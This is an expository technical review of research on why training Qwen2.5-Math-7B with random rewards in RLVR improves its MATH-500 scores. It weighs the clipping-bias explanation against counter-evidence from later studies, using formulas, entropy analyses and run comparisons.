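In *What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?*, Gao (2026) proposes dividing the total gain from RLVR into three parts: the gain from random rewards, the additional gain from majority-vote rewards, and the further gain from correct rewards. In a simulation of a "Qwen-Math-like" model, where random rewards have almost no effect, the second part, which Gao calls elicitation, makes up 98% of the second and third parts combined. Gao did not train Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,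 random rewards left the score unchanged at 44%, but the test had only 50 problems.

The 98% figure therefore gives no information about the random-reward gain, but the same subtraction works on the scores from Shao and colleagues. Of the 29.1 points that ground-truth training added, random rewards account for 21.4, majority vote adds another 5.7, and correct labels add the last 2.0. If the starting score is 64.3% instead of 49.4%, the random-reward gain falls to 6.5 points and the other two stay the same, so the random-reward share of the total drops from 74% to 46%.

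## Switching clipping off

Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code raises its score, but that does not explain how random rewards could lead it to write more code. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code to clipping. They worked out what clipping should do to the average update, then trained the model without clipping to see whether the gains disappeared.

### What clipping does to the average update

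Without clipping, random rewards raise and lower each token's probability equally on average, so the expected update is zero. With clipping, once earlier updates have raised a token's probability ratio above 1.2, positive advantages no longer raise its probability but negative ones still lower it, so the average update lowers it.

Below 0.8 the opposite happens. Negative advantages no longer contribute and positive ones still do, so the average push is upwards. Between 0.8 and 1.2 both kinds of push remain and cancel out. In symbols, the clipping bias is:

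$$\text{Bias}=\mu\;\mathbb{E}\left[\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if }0.8\le\rho\le 1.2\\ -\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1.2\end{cases}\right],\qquad \mu = P(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid A>0]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\rho$ is the direction that makes the token more probable, and $\mu$ is the average size of the advantage, counting clipped terms as zero. For groups of 16 and a reward probability of one half, $\mu$ is about 0.48.

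The derivation assumes that a rollout's advantage is independent of its tokens' ratios. This is reasonable here because each rollout is used in only one of the eight updates in a round, so any drift in its ratios before that update comes from the random rewards given to other rollouts.

Every push in the formula moves the token's probability back towards its value when the model wrote the rollouts. By itself, this only restrains change and doesn't explain why a common behaviour would become more common.

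### From restraint to amplification

To explain how a restraint can lead to amplification, Shao and colleagues compare a likely token with an unlikely one. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, and no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore only push this token up, which happens if its probability falls below 0.68. If a token starts at 0.02, clipping pushes it down once it passes 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016.

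Shao and colleagues infer that clipping limits how much unlikely tokens can increase in probability while leaving likely tokens free to increase, so the model concentrates on what it already does. They adapted the idea from work on DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. DAPO's developers argue, in a passage Lambert quotes in Interconnects, that the upper clip doesn't let the probability of unlikely "exploration" tokens increase enough.

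This inference is a conjecture, because the formula gives the direction of the push at each edge of the range but not how often tokens cross each edge. Unlikely tokens do cross more easily. A language model computes probabilities from a score for each token. If the other scores stay fixed, the 0.02 token reaches its upper limit after its score rises by about 0.19, while the 0.85 token reaches its lower limit only after its score falls by about 0.98. But clipping also pushes unlikely tokens up when they fall too far, so the net effect depends on which push is stronger.

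Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two edges separately through their effect on policy entropy. For the choice of a single token, entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Lower entropy means more predictable output. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. With an 85% to 15% split the entropy is 0.42, and with a 95% to 5% split it is 0.20.

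Park and colleagues found that when one token has most of the probability, the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it. The tokens that rise above 1.2 times their old probability are then nearly always unlikely alternatives, and pushing them down returns probability to the dominant token. The lower clip helps keep the same alternatives from falling much further. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. In a model that started with random weights, whose choices are close to uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

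With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the upper clip had the larger effect, so random rewards lowered entropy overall. One likely reason is that the gradient of the ratio is proportional to the ratio, so it is larger for a token at 1.3 than for one at 0.7. To measure the effect of a single update, Park and colleagues also copied a model after its first update and changed only the clipping in the second. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. That test used real rewards, but it shows that the result does not depend on the simplified updates in their proof.

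These results support the conjecture for individual tokens, but they do not show that a behavior such as code reasoning must become more frequent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers. If the choice between code and ordinary language depended on a single token, and the token for code had a probability of 0.65, the upper limit on that probability would be 0.78, which training could easily reach. Clipping would then restrict the increase in code too, at least until the next round reset the limits.

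Random rewards lowered entropy in all three model families that Park and colleagues tested (Qwen, Llama and OLMo). This fits Shao and colleagues' view that clipping has the same effect on every model, but raises scores only where the behaviour it favours correlates with correct answers.

### Three ways to avoid clipping

Clipping has no effect in the first of a round's eight updates, because every ratio is still 1. With only one update per round, no ratio would ever leave the clipping range. Shao and colleagues could therefore avoid clipping by changing the batch sizes to give one update per round, as well as by deleting it from the code.

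| Training with random rewards | Updates per round | Result on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clipping | 8 | Consistent gains |
| Clipping deleted from the code | 8 | Very different results from run to run, some of them high |
| All 1,024 rollouts in one update | 1 | Stable, with no clear gain |
| 8 questions per round instead of 64 | 1 | Stable, with no clear gain |

Two results from the main comparison, which lasted 650 steps, fit the conjecture. Code became more common only with clipping, and the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose with clipping but stayed about level without it.

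The two batch-size tests are weaker evidence than they look because their runs made one eighth as many updates per step. Their 650 steps included only as many updates as about 81 steps of the standard run. Random rewards work slowly even with clipping, so the flat scores may partly reflect less training.

Removing clipping from the code keeps all eight updates and is the fairer comparison, but its results are the least clear. Shao and colleagues found no meaningful improvement on average across random seeds, though some runs reached high accuracy. They suggest that noisy updates sometimes reinforce a useful pattern by accident, and leave the exact mechanism to later work. Results varied so much between runs that it would take many runs to rule out a modest average gain.

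The formula also fits the general pattern in the runs with different reward probabilities. The model eventually improved at every nonzero probability Shao and colleagues tried, and $\mu$ is positive for every probability between 0 and 1. When no rollout receives a reward, $\mu$ is zero.

The gain at a reward probability of 0.001 is harder to explain by clipping. At that probability, about 36% of rounds contain no group with a reward, and another 37% contain exactly one. When there is only one, no earlier group in the round has moved the ratios, so clipping could act only if the optimiser, which adjusts the model's weights, carried over momentum from previous rounds. Only about 27% of rounds contain two or more rewarded groups, but the model eventually gained about as much as it did when a fair coin decided the rewards.

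### Gains without clipping

Peter Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got a different result when they removed clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, using the same questions, learning rate and clipping range as Shao and colleagues but a different prompt. Their model started at about 64% on MATH-500, while Shao and colleagues' started at 49.4%. Without clipping, the average score over six runs rose to 70%, close to the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached with clipping. Scores fell in some of the runs with clipping.

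Chen and colleagues also counted how often clipping took effect. It never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%, or four tokens in an answer of 4,096. They then narrowed the clipping range from 0.2 on either side of 1 to 0.15 and 0.1. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% regardless of the range. If clipping caused the gain, we might expect a narrower range to increase it.

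Entropy fell during training with clipping, as Park and colleagues' work would predict, and rose without it. But accuracy often improved while entropy was rising, so the model did not need to become more predictable to score higher. Accuracy could also fall along with entropy, as it did in one run when Chen and colleagues trained the model on harder AIME problems with clipping.

The analysis by Park and colleagues does not predict the rise in entropy, because it gives an entropy change of zero when rewards are random and nothing is clipped. It leaves out smaller effects that depend on the square of the step size, which can change a model systematically even when the expected update is zero. In the simplest case Chen and colleagues analyse, a choice between two options, these effects raise entropy when the split is more lopsided than about 82% to 18%. They estimated that Qwen2.5-Math-7B met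 the corresponding condition on 358 of 500 training questions.

Random rewards also helped a model outside the Qwen family, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is a Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. With clipping, its average score over six runs rose from 66% to 74%. Without clipping, one run rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients became too large. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose only from 48% to 49%.

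The Llama result is a problem for any explanation that applies only to Qwen. It is less clear evidence against memorisation, because the paper contradicts itself about contamination. The main text describes the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, while an appendix calls the Llama family uncontaminated.

### Whether the clipping bias is too small to matter

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal. With their settings, the average absolute size of the unclipped training objective for a rollout is at least 17 times that of the correction the upper clip makes to it.

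This comparison leaves out direction. With random rewards, the unclipped term is positive as often as negative, so its effects tend to cancel over many updates. A smaller push that always points the same way would accumulate. Suppose each update combines a random push of size 17, up or down, with a steady push of size 1. After $n$ updates, the random pushes typically add up to about $17\sqrt{n}$ and the steady ones to $n$, so the steady total is larger after $17^2 = 289$ updates. After the 2,400 updates in a 300-step run, the steady total is 2,400 and the random total is typically about 830.

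Real training is more complicated than this, and the true ratio could be much larger than the lower bound of 17. The bound also doesn't rule out a lasting effect from clipping. The entropy results suggest there is one, since entropy fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it, even though clipping affected only about one token in a thousand. The improvement in runs without clipping is much stronger evidence than the bound against the explanation in "Spurious Rewards".

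### Why stronger models might benefit

In place of clipping, Chen and colleagues propose a "reward-misalignment" model. It measures how much credit correct answers lose when random rewards replace accurate ones. Suppose $n_c$ of a group's $G$ rollouts are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct rollouts a total reward above the group mean of $n_c(1-n_c/G)$. With a fair coin, the loss $\Delta$ relative to that total has the following mean and variance:

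$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

With 8 correct rollouts out of 16, the average loss is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct, they fall to 1.75 and 0.44. For stronger models, a larger share of the loss also comes from leaving correct answers unrewarded rather than from rewarding wrong ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that random rewards do less harm to a model that already gets most questions right, and that such a model is more likely to improve.

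The mathematical model gives a plausible reason why training is smoother for stronger language models, but it does not explain why their scores go up. The average loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given, so random rewards give correct answers no net credit on average, however strong the language model is. The formulas are also symmetric, so a group with 2 correct answers has the same average loss and variance as one with 14, although the mathematical model is supposed to favour the second.

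### Other algorithms and inconsistent gains

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found no consistent gain from random rewards even with clipping. In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, do not use clipping and are designed to follow the true gradient of the expected reward. Both left the model's performance flat with random rewards and improved it only with accurate ones. The other two were PPO and the newer GRPO, which takes its clipping rule from PPO. With random rewards, they changed performance considerably in either direction. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

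Oertell and colleagues also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping, did not. This is good evidence that GRPO can amplify an existing tendency without any useful reward. It does not show that clipping alone is responsible, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation and REINFORCE does not.

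The flat results for RLOO and REBEL fit the clipping explanation better than the gains Chen and colleagues found without clipping. But the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, used a batch of 64 instead of 128, and used a learning rate one-fifth of that in the other two studies. A lower learning rate changes the ratios less, so clipping has less to act on, and it also slows any random drift. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in RLVR rewards, calls the cause of the random-reward gains an open question because the studies behind the competing explanations used different prompts, clipping settings and models.
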